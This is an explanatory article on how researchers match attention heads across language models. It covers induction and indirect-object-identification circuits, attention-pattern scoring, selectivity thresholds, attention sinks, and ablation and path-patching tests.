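# Matching attention heads across language models by attention pattern and ablation

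## What does it mean for heads in two models to have the same role?

Matching attention heads across language models is a task in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. A study usually takes one narrow behaviour in one model, finds the few parts that produce it, and describes what each part does. Other researchers then want to know whether a second model has parts that do the same things, because findings from a small model would then carry over to larger ones, which take far more effort to analyse. Otherwise, they have to start the analysis again with every new model.

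The parts at issue here are attention heads, and "the same" has several meanings for them, some much easier to establish than others.

### What an attention head does

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which much of this research uses, has 12 layers; GPT-3 has 96. Each layer calculates an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds at a token's position stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position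 into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction.

Much of this calculation happens separately at each position, and only attention heads carry information from one position to another. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, with 12 working in parallel in each layer. By convention, "9.9" means head 9 in layer 9, with both counts starting at zero.

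At position $i$, a head adds the following to the residual stream:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $d$ is the number of dimensions inside the head, often 64 or 128. The attention pattern $A_{ij}$ comes from comparing a query vector at the current position ($W_Q x_i$) with a key vector at each available position ($W_K x_j$), and its values sum to one over $j$. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ make up the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ make up the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends there.

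A head's QK and OV circuits are separable, as Elhage and colleagues stress. With the attention pattern fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads. The attention pattern therefore gives no information about the OV circuit. Two heads can attend to the same token while one raises that token's logit and the other lowers it.

### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

The simplest well-understood case of heads working together is predicting repeated text. If a text contains token A followed by B, and A later appears again, as in "A B ... A", then B is a good guess for the next token. Elhage and colleagues worked out how small models with two attention layers make this guess.

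Completing the pattern A B … A with B takes two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head at the position of B attends one step back, to A, and writes information about A into the residual stream at B. In the later layer, an induction head at the second A compares its query with the keys of all earlier positions. The key at B now carries information about A, so the match is strong and the induction head attends to B. Its OV circuit then copies B, raising B's logit.

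This kind of link, in which one head's output changes the keys of another, is called K-composition. A model with a single attention layer therefore cannot build an induction head this way. When the text contains no earlier copy of the current token, the induction head attends to the first token in the text and contributes little. The mechanism does not depend on which tokens A and B are, so it works even on random tokens that never appeared together in training.

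Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, wanted to study the same heads in much larger models, where it is far harder to work out a mechanism from the weights, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). This definition is looser than the two-head mechanism, so two heads can both meet it while working differently. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that some two-layer models use a head that attends further back than one token, presumably to match longer stretches of text, and that models which store position information in the residual stream can use another algorithm.

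### The circuit for indirect objects

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the fullest early account of head roles in a real model. They studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task they named indirect object identification (IOI). Over 100,000 sentences of this form, the model preferred the indirect object ("Mary") to the repeated subject ("John") 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference (the right name's logit minus the wrong name's) was 3.56, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

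To solve the task, a model can list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that do something like this. They worked backwards from the logits, at each step looking for heads whose output affected the heads they had already found, but the circuit is easier to follow from input to output.

The circuit begins at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads, such as 0.1 and 3.0, attend from there directly to the first "John". In a parallel route, previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 move information about the first "John" to the next token, "went", and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went". In ordinary induction, this would promote "went" as the next word. In this circuit, later heads instead use the output as information that "John" is repeated and where it first appeared.

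The S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) operate at the final token, "to", and on average put about half of their attention on the second "John". They move the information that earlier heads wrote there into the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John". This signal carries both the name and the position to avoid, and the position has the larger effect. When Wang and colleagues substituted S-inhibition outputs with only the position signal reversed, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit. Reversing only the name signal reduced the difference to 1.77.

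In the last step, name-mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend from "to" to the names earlier in the sentence, mostly to "Mary" because of the S-inhibition heads, and copy the names they attend to. To check the copying separately from the attention, Wang and colleagues ran names directly through each head's OV circuit. The input name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

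| Role | Heads in GPT-2 small | Attends from → to | What the output does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" → first "John" | Lets induction heads find "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0; 0.10 less clearly | second "John" → first "John" | Signals the repeat and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9; 5.8, 5.9 less clearly | second "John" → "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
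| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" → second "John" | Steers name-movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" → "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" → "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" → names, varying by head | Mostly takes over when name-movers are missing |

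The last two rows were unexpected. Negative name-movers have the same attention pattern as name-movers but write the opposite. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong. The researchers discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name-movers at once. They expected the behaviour to break down, but the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads compensated. Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like name-movers even before the removal, two attend equally to both names, and two mainly follow the subject.

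This circuit produces 87% of the full model's logit difference when every head outside it is switched off. But a deliberate search found combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by as much as 3.09 in logit difference. Anyone who uses the circuit as a template for other models will therefore be working without some relevant parts of the original model. Wang and colleagues also say they skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time.

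### Why head 9.9 has no counterpart elsewhere

Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small is a name-mover, but there is no reason to expect head 9.9 in another model to be one. A layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the order of the heads doesn't matter. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) shows formally that reordering the heads in a layer, moving each head's four matrices together, leaves the model's output exactly the same. Twelve heads allow about 479 million orderings per layer, and the one a model ends up with depends on the random numbers at the start of training. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) concludes that even two models with the same architecture and training data need not have the same function at the same head number.

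The layer number is a little more informative, because layers run in a fixed order and an induction head has to come after the previous-token head it relies on. But models differ in depth and in heads per layer. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, searched for name-mover patterns in three openly released models with about a billion active parameters each. The top candidate was head 13.1 in Pythia 1B, 12.9 in OLMo 1B and 12.14 in OLMoE 1B-7B. GPT-2 small doesn't have these layers, since its layers run from 0 to 11.

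Matching heads by relative depth instead, say "three quarters of the way through", works only roughly. Trott followed previous-token attention in four sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data, using nine random starts for each size. The pattern emerged at a consistent time, after about 2 billion tokens of training, but the position of the heads that showed it varied considerably more. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) reports that when researchers retrain a model of the same design, the heads in the middle layers change most, while the residual stream stays comparatively stable. Several of the heads with IOI roles in GPT-2 small are in those middle layers.

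A head's role can change with further training, even though its number stays the same. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) reports an example in GPT-2 small, which was trained further on IOI sentences. After three passes through the data, head 10.10, originally a backup name-mover, behaved like a regular name-mover, and its direct contribution to the logits had risen from 0.4 to 1.8.

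### Three levels of sameness

A head's index number doesn't indicate its role, so researchers have to match heads across models by what they do. "This model has a name-mover head too" can then mean three things of differing strength.

In the weakest sense, two heads have the same role if they have the same attention pattern. For example, a head in the new model might attend from the last token to the indirect object, as head 9.9 does in GPT-2 small. Checking this takes little compute, because running a batch of sentences through a model once gives the attention patterns of all its heads. Trott calls such a match necessary but not sufficient for saying that a head has a given function.

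A stronger claim is that removing the head lowers the logit difference in the new model, as it did in the old one. This is a causal claim, so testing it requires intervening in the model.

The strongest claim is that the two heads have the same place in their models' chains of computation. For name-movers, this means that S-inhibition heads direct the attention of both, and that both copy a name and send the result to the output. Establishing this requires testing the connections between heads as well as the heads themselves. Trott calls this "relational" correspondence and lists it alongside correspondence in function, position, timing during training and location in weight space. Of these, Trott treats function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same.

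Even within the GPT-2 small circuit, heads can match at one of these levels but not at another. Head 10.7 has the attention pattern of a name-mover, but its direct effect on the answer is negative. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 pass the behavioural test for induction on random tokens, but in IOI their output serves as a position signal for the S-inhibition heads, so their place in the chain depends on the task.

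If removing a head has little effect, the head was not necessarily idle. The three name-movers have the right pattern and connections, but removing them lowers the logit difference by only 5% because backup heads compensate. A large effect does not identify a head's role either. With only the circuit running, Wang and colleagues cut the logit difference from around 3 to 0.24 by removing the S-inhibition heads and to 0.60 by removing the duplicate-token heads. Those two drops alone are not enough to tell which group did what.

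Researchers can also compare whole models without matching individual heads. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two explanations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. They estimate this by altering parts of each model outside its circuit and comparing the resulting internal vectors. On IOI, their similarity score averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This is evidence that the two families perform the task differently. However, the score doesn't show which head in one model corresponds to which in the other, and the procedure requires a known circuit for each model.

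Researchers disagreed about whether attention weights show what causes a model's output before anyone had mapped the IOI circuit. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different attention weights often left a recurrent network's prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this did not rule out attention as an explanation, since whether it counts as one depends on what "explanation" means.

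Researchers usually start with the attention pattern because it is the easiest property to measure. They hope that heads with the same pattern will also have the same effect when removed and occupy the same place in the chain. For transformer heads, the dispute then becomes a question of how many heads with the expected pattern in a new model also have each of the other two properties. Either share may be low. When Xu removed the five heads with the strongest name-mover pattern from OLMoE, accuracy on IOI fell by 18 percentage points, but doing the same in Pythia 1B raised it by 7.

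## How is a head scored for a role from its attention pattern?

Before removing the five heads with the strongest name-mover pattern, Xu had to score every head in each model on how well it fits that pattern. To compute such a pattern score, a researcher normally runs the model on text where it is clear which tokens a head with the role would attend to, measures how much attention each head puts on those tokens, and averages over many cases.

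### Scores on repeated random tokens

Previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads are usually scored on a list of $N$ random tokens, written twice after a start token. With the start token at position 0, the first copy fills positions 1 to $N$ and the second fills $N+1$ to $2N$. For each token in the second copy, the matching token in the first copy is $N$ positions back, and the token that followed that match is $N-1$ positions back.

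A head's attention weights form a grid, with a row for each current position $i$ and a column for each position $j$ it can attend to. Positions a fixed distance back lie along a diagonal of this grid, so each role has a diagonal of its own. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, scored heads in Pythia models by averaging attention along these diagonals:

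$$\text{previous-token} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{2N} A_{i,\,i-1}$$

$$\text{duplicate-token} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} A_{N+m,\,m}$$

$$\text{induction} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{m=1}^{N-1} A_{N+m,\,m+1}$$

Here $m$ is a token's place in the list, so its second copy is at position $N+m$. The induction score is the prefix-matching half of Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head. It omits the final token, whose target would fall at the start of the second copy. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for this score. All three scores run from 0 to 1.

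In the sequence "[start] A B C A B C", $N$ is 3 and the second A is at position 4. This example uses invented attention values for a head processing that A.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | [start] | A | B | C | A (current) |
| Target for | none | duplicate-token | induction | previous-token | none |
| Attention | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

At this position the head scores 0.55 for induction, 0.05 for duplicate-token and 0.04 for previous-token. The full induction score would average the 0.55 with the attention from the second B to the first C. In a shorter list such as "A B A B", a previous-token head and an induction head would get the same score at the second A, because the token just before it is also the token that followed the first A.

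Random tokens remove other reasons for attending to the target. In ordinary text, a head at the second "Harry" might attend to an earlier "Potter" because "Potter" is a name, or because the two words often occur together. Among random tokens, only the repetition distinguishes the target. The same test works in any model, and nobody has to label the targets by hand.

Studies choose their "random" tokens in different ways. Bajaj's team repeats a list of 1,000 common tokens. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), which sets out the screening method used in the IOI study, draws the two test tokens from entries 100 to 10,000 of the vocabulary. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) shuffles the tokens of a real document to avoid tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data.

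Software now does most of this scoring. TransformerLens, an open-source library that Bajaj and colleagues used, includes a head detector that compares each head's attention grid with a template for one of the three roles. Neel Nanda, who started the library, also published an "induction mosaic", a set of heatmaps showing the induction score of every head in dozens of open models.

Raw scores are hard to compare between papers. Bajaj's team reports an average induction score of 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.54 for Mistral-7B, with little variation around the average. By the formula above, a typical Mistral head would put more than half its attention on one token out of more than a thousand. Researchers usually find that only a few heads in a model do this, so the reported values may have been rescaled. A head's rank within its own model is safer to use than its raw score.

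### What random tokens miss

Some heads do something close to induction that a test on random tokens cannot detect. In *HeadVis*, their paper on Anthropic's open-source tool for browsing attention heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches rhymes. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after an earlier "dream". Literal induction would need an earlier "gleam". Other heads match words across languages, or match opposites. In this model, early-layer induction heads mostly copy literally, and the heads that match more loosely appear in the middle layers.

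HeadVis computes its induction score on ordinary text but still counts only exact repeats of a token, so it also misses these heads. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a related role.

Feucht and colleagues also found heads that copy whole words. If "waxwing" is split into "w", "ax" and "wing", an ordinary induction head about to copy the word attends to its first token, "w". The word-copying heads attend to the last token, "wing", where the model is more likely to have stored the whole word's meaning. They identified these heads by adding a separate score for attention to a word's last token. Scores on lists of unrelated tokens would mostly miss these heads, because such lists contain no multi-token words to copy.

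One head can also have several roles. Luger's team shows an early-layer head in Haiku that attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from each line break to the one before. In the first two cases it attends to the previous token, but only for particular pairs of tokens. This head would probably score low as a previous-token head on random tokens and much higher on text full of dates.

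### Scores for the name-mover and S-inhibition roles

Name-movers and S-inhibition heads need sentences with names in them, so their scores come from IOI prompts. Xu used 500 prompts built from 42 names and measured attention from the final "to". With IO for the position of the indirect object ("Mary"), and S1 and S2 for the first and second mention of the subject ("John"), the two scores are:

$$\text{name-mover} = \frac{\bar a(\text{IO})}{\max\big(\bar a(\text{S1}),\,\bar a(\text{S2})\big)}, \qquad \text{S-inhibition} = \frac{\max\big(\bar a(\text{S1}),\,\bar a(\text{S2})\big)}{\max\big(\bar a(\text{IO}),\,\varepsilon\big)}$$

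Here $\bar a$ is the head's average attention to that position, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A head that puts 0.40 of its attention on "Mary", 0.05 on the first "John" and 0.10 on the second has a name-mover score of 4 and an S-inhibition score of 0.25.

The highest name-mover score was 19.9 in Pythia 1B, 4.3 in OLMo 1B and 7.7 in OLMoE. Xu took the five highest-scoring heads in each model as candidates, a rule that produces five candidates even in a model with no name-movers. OLMo's fifth candidate attends to the right name only 2.25 times as much as to the wrong one. The score is also only a ratio, so it doesn't reflect how much attention the two names receive. A head with 2% of its attention on "Mary" and 0.1% on "John" would score 20, slightly above the best head in Pythia.

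The stricter S-inhibition screen requires a ratio of at least 2 and at least 0.1 of the head's attention on the subject, then ranks heads by that attention. The top candidates put 0.50 (Pythia), 0.47 (OLMo) and 0.55 (OLMoE) on the subject, close to the half or so that Wang and colleagues found for S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. But the GPT-2 heads attend to the second "John", while Xu's score counts attention to either mention. The score also can't distinguish a head that steers name-movers away from "John" from one that copies "John" to the output. Tigges and colleagues instead used a causal test to classify S-inhibition heads, checking whether interfering with a head changed where the name-movers attended.

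### The copy score

Wang and colleagues' test of whether a head copies names gives a number called the copy score, which Tigges and colleagues also used to find name-movers in Pythia. It works as follows:

1. Take the residual stream at a name, after the first layer's MLP (the part of a layer that works on each position separately).
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrices, as if the head put all of its attention on that name.
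3. Convert the result into logits, using the model's final normalisation and output matrix.
4. Check whether the name is among the five highest logits.

The copy score is the share of names that pass:

$$\text{copy score} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\Big[\,s \in \text{top}_5\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(W_O W_V\, x_s)\big)\Big]$$

$S$ is the set of names, $x_s$ is the vector from step 1, LN is the normalisation and $W_U$ is the output matrix. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the name is in the top five and 0 otherwise.

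Attention scores cannot separate name-movers from negative name-movers such as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, but the copy score can. However, the copy score assumes perfect attention to the name, so a head that would copy any token it attended to can pass even if it never attends to names in IOI. The score also uses a vector from the first layer, while a name-mover in layer 9 reads a vector that eight more layers have added to.

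Tigges's team counted a head as a name-mover if its copy score was above 10%. That threshold is low compared with the scores of the name-movers in GPT-2 small, which were above 95%, and some ordinary heads may well exceed it. The team also measured each head's direct effect on the logits, and the heads they classified accounted for most of the total effect. They concede that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but argue that applying the same ones at every stage of training makes the stages comparable.

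### What a 50× selectivity threshold requires

Xu scores heads by selectivity, the ratio of a head's attention on the target to a baseline. The ratio accounts for text length, since an attention weight of 0.05 is high in a 1,000-token text but low in a 10-token one. Xu measures each head's selectivity at the end of 256-token sequences for six patterns: induction, previous-token, duplicate-token, first-token, self (the current position) and local (two to five tokens back). A head needs a selectivity of at least 30× to receive a label, 50× to enter the induction circuit and 100× to enter the previous-token circuit.

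The paper prints this formula, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context and $k$ the number of target positions:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to target}}{1/(T-k)}$$

This cannot have produced the reported results. With 256 tokens and one target, the baseline is 1/255, so a head with all of its attention on the target would get the maximum score of 255. The paper reports previous-token selectivities of 27,776 for a GPT-2-sized model, 81,792 for Pythia 160M and 98 million for head 3.5 in Pythia 1B.

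Other passages in the paper indicate that the baseline is the attention the head actually puts on other positions. For one small model, Xu lists this measured attention for the 16 heads of the first layer, at around 0.003 to 0.004, and divides by it. For early checkpoints of Pythia 1B, Xu switched to a more precise number format because the baseline had become too small for the usual one. A fixed baseline of 1/255 would never cause that problem. The formula in use therefore appears to be:

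$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to target}}{\text{average attention to other positions}}$$

The "other positions" must also exclude the targets of the remaining patterns. Xu gives head 4.1 in Pythia 1B a selectivity of 1,433 for the first token and 73 for the previous token. If each baseline covered all 255 non-target positions, the head would have to put 85% of its attention on the first token and 22% on the previous one, which adds up to more than 100%. If the baseline excludes the targets of all the patterns, the head puts about 72% of its attention on the first token and, despite the selectivity of 73, only about 4% on the previous one.

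This has a large effect on what a threshold requires. Suppose a head puts a share $R$ of its attention on the target and the $n$ other positions together, and spreads the part that misses the target evenly. To reach a selectivity of $\tau$, it must put

$$a = \frac{\tau R}{\tau + n}$$

on the target. The table applies this to the 50× threshold, leaving only the first token out of the baseline for simplicity.

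| Tokens in context | Printed formula | Measured baseline, nothing on the first token | Measured baseline, 95% on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | impossible (maximum 12×) | 82% | 4.1% |
| 256 | 20% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 1,024 | 4.9% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

At 256 tokens, a head that puts most of its attention on the first token can qualify as an induction head with less than 1% of its attention on the induction target. In a 13-token prompt, the length used in Xu's variable-binding task, a head that doesn't favor the first token would need 82%. The same cut-off is very loose in the first case and very strict in the second. For task prompts, Xu ranks the heads and takes the top five instead of using a cut-off.

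When the ratio is high, it exaggerates small differences in attention. If the remaining attention is spread evenly, 27,776× corresponds to 99.1% on the previous token and 81,792× to 99.7%, so a threefold difference in the ratio hardly changes what the head reads. The score of 98 million may be partly an artefact. Xu's S-inhibition formula has a small constant in its denominator. If this score also has one, and it is $10^{-8}$, then 98% of attention on the previous token would give exactly 98 million.

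Xu first chose the 50× threshold by testing Pythia 410M, where 11 of 384 heads passed and removing them all ended induction. In other models, changing the threshold affects the list of candidates to different degrees. In Pythia 1B, 3 heads pass at 50×, 6 at 30× and 11 at 10×. In OLMoE, the same 4 heads pass at 30× and 50×, while in OLMo 1B, 3 pass at 50× and 2 at 100×. In Xu's ablation tests, the heads that pass at 50× account for at least 94% of the effect in each of these three models. This supports using the threshold for induction on this batch of 256-token sequences.

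### Attention sinks

The 95% in the table's last column is plausible. Attention weights sum to one, so a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. In many heads it goes to the first token, as it does in induction heads when there is nothing to copy. Researchers call this pattern an attention sink.

A head gets the first-token label when the first token is its strongest pattern, at 30× or more. Xu reports that 43% to 78% of heads carry this label. In Xu's method paper, the share ranges from 54% in Pythia 1B to 78% in OLMo 1B for the three models in the IOI study, but is only 20% in a GPT-2-sized model. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports no first-token heads in layers 0 and 1 at any of the ten points checked in the training of each of the three larger models.

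Because so many heads are sinks, labelling each head by its strongest pattern hides other roles. Head 12.8 in OLMo 1B gets the first-token label, but it is also one of the model's three induction heads at 50× and its second-ranked name-mover candidate. In Pythia 1B, the top candidates for name-mover (13.1) and S-inhibition (12.1) both have the first-token label. Excluding all the sinks would therefore discard the heads that rank highest in the IOI screens.

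Xu solves this by screening all heads for one role at a time and ignoring their other patterns. In Pythia 410M, screening all 384 heads for induction found 11 induction heads, while labelling only the 80 heads that scored highest on a general measure of specialisation found one. But Xu's previous-token screen still requires previous-token attention to be the head's strongest pattern, and the IOI study states the same condition for induction, which would exclude OLMo's head 12.8.

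### Value-weighted attention

Another remedy is to correct the attention itself. Each attention weight multiplies a value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$. If the first token's value vector is very short, the head can put most of its attention there and write almost nothing. Feucht and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector, and rescale so that the row sums to one again:

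$$\tilde A_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j \rVert}{\sum_k A_{ik}\,\lVert v_k \rVert}$$

In the earlier example, the head put 0.30 of its attention on the start token and 0.55 on B. If the start token's value vector has length 0.1 and all the others have length 1, the products of attention weight and value-vector length sum to 0.73. The start token's share falls to 0.04 and B's rises to 0.75.

Weighting attention by the length of the value vector makes the score better reflect how much a head contributes, but not what effect that contribution has. A long value vector for "Mary" could raise or lower the logit of "Mary", or do something unrelated to it. In Llama-2-7b, value-weighted attention to the induction target correlated at 0.63 with a causal measure of how much each head helps copy a token, so the two rankings agree only in part.

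### A noise floor from random targets

Fixed thresholds such as 50× don't adjust to the model or the prompt. Xu instead measured how high the induction score gets when a head has no reason to attend to the target. The test replaces the real target with a random position with no special role, 500 times per model, and uses the 99th percentile of the resulting scores as a noise floor. Because this floor comes from the same model and text as the real scores, it reflects the context length and how much attention the sinks absorb.

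The floor was below 2× in all five models tested, compared with the threshold of 50×. In Pythia 1B, about 33 of 128 heads (26%) were above the floor, but only 3 reached 50×. In OLMoE, 27% of heads were above the floor, and in OLMo 1B, 5% were. Some heads will exceed the floor by chance, since one random target in a hundred does so by definition. In a model with 256 heads, that would be two or three heads.

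A head that passes the floor attends to the induction target more than chance would explain. Xu uses 2× as a first filter, which leaves between 21% and 38% of heads for closer study and misses none of those at 10× or above. The same procedure could set a floor for a 13-token prompt, although a prompt that short has few positions without a special role to choose from.

### Do heads keep their labels on other samples?

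To test whether labels depend on the choice of text, Xu labelled the 30 top-ranked heads of the GPT-2-sized model at five positions between token 50 and token 255. Of the 14 heads that attend mainly to their own position, 11 kept the label at all five positions, as did 7 of the 9 previous-token heads. Most of the changes were between these two labels. About one label in five therefore depended on the position chosen. Induction labels cannot be checked this way, because the induction target exists only where the current token has an earlier copy.

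Induction labels did stay the same when Xu continued training the same model on a different collection of web text, with the same five heads above 50× before and after. Both collections are in English, though, and the extra training was short. All of the selectivity scores come from one fixed batch of sequences per test, and Xu has not systematically tested how much a different batch would change them for the three larger models.

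Work on whole circuits gives reason to try several batches. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which the model sees "A B C D ... A B C" and must produce D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, or from a control sample that followed the natural frequencies. For each of the five conditions, they ran an automated circuit search three times in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

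The circuits differed between bands and between repeated runs within the same band, and the ones for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only with one band's tokens also helped on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. The researchers conclude that each search finds one of many interchangeable versions of the same mechanism.

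This result means that two lists of components can differ because of the sample, even when the model is doing the same thing. It doesn't translate directly into a share of heads that keep their labels, because these circuits are sets of connections. The choice of "random" tokens may also matter, since low-numbered vocabulary entries like those Xu draws from tend to be common tokens. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. For attention patterns, the equivalent would be to score heads on several batches, with both rare and common tokens, and keep the heads that pass in most of them.

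## How is a candidate head tested by ablation?

A head that passes the screen attends where a head with its role should. To test whether the model relies on that head, a researcher removes it, runs the prompts again and measures how much worse the model performs. The conclusion can depend on what the researcher puts in place of the head's output, where in the code they put it, how they measure the damage and what they compare the damage with.

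### Zero, mean and resample ablation

On a given kind of prompt, part of a head's output is always the same and part varies with the prompt:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

For a name-mover head on IOI prompts, $\mu$ might encode that a name comes next, while $\delta(x)$ might encode which name. The three common kinds of ablation affect these parts differently.

| Ablation | The head's output becomes | A drop in performance means the model needs |
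|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | something the head writes, constant or varying |
| Mean | $\mu$ | the part that varies across the reference prompts |
| Resample | $\mu + \delta(x')$, from another prompt $x'$ | the information that differs between $x$ and $x'$ |

Zeroing a head can harm a model's performance for reasons unrelated to the head's role. Later layers received the head's mean output $\mu$ as part of their input throughout training and may have come to depend on it as a fixed offset. Removing $\mu$ gives those layers inputs unlike those in training. Wang and colleagues suspected this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results, so they used mean ablation instead. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes a related problem. When a model was cut down to the parts needed for one task, more parts had to be kept if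 the rest were zeroed than if they were replaced with averages.

Zeroing heads and mean ablation sometimes have similar effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Zeroing them cut performance by 41%, mean ablation cut it by 36%, and zeroing five random heads cut it by 6%. But in pilot tests for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models, mean ablation was often too weak to distinguish clearly between groups of heads. The researchers therefore zeroed heads, and took a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the group in some way.

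The result of mean ablation depends on which prompts are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, because an average over IOI sentences would still contain the information that one name occurs twice. They also averaged within each sentence template, so that each position always had the same grammatical function. Xu instead replaces each head's output with its average over the task's own batch of prompts. In IOI, this preserves whatever the head writes on every IOI sentence, so the measured effect of heads that signal the repetition may be too small.

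Resample ablation replaces the head's output with the output it produced on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally prefer it to the other two. It tends to disturb later layers less, and it lets the researcher choose which information to change. The test misses any head whose output is the same on both prompts, so the choice of prompts matters a great deal.

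*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) shows how much the result can depend on which words are altered. Zhang and Nanda reversed the ablation procedure by starting from an altered IOI sentence in GPT-2 small and restoring one head's original output at a time. This tests whether the head is enough to bring the behaviour back, whereas ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they altered only the second "John", they found at most one of the three name-movers. When they altered the first two names instead, they found all three in almost every version of the test.

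### Testing a connection with path patching

Ablating a head can affect everything that comes after it, so the result doesn't show which later component used the head's output. A role includes that connection. S-inhibition heads, for example, are supposed to act on the queries of name-movers. Wang and colleagues invented path patching to test such links one at a time. For S-inhibition head 8.6, it works like this:

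1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and save every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the IOI sentence again, holding every head at its saved IOI output except 8.6, which gets its output from the other sentence.
3. In that run, record the queries that the name-movers would compute.
4. Run the IOI sentence a last time with only those queries swapped in, and let everything after them recalculate.
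5. Compare the logit difference with the unaltered model's, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Step 2 keeps the other heads fixed, so head 8.6 cannot affect the name-movers through them. Step 2 does recompute the MLPs, so an effect that passes through an MLP still counts as direct.

All four S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference through this connection, and patching them together made the name-movers attend more to the first "John". The same method showed that only previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 had a sizeable effect through the induction heads' keys at "went". No head had a significant effect through the queries, which is evidence against a different induction mechanism that Olsson and colleagues described in GPT-2.

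In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method to measure how much of a behaviour a set of connections explains. They studied a small model with two attention layers, one previous-token head and two induction heads. In one test, the induction heads' keys received the real text only through the previous-token head, and everything else that fed the keys came from unrelated text. A score of 100% would mean the model predicted every token as well as before, and 0% would mean it did as badly as when the induction heads received only unrelated text.

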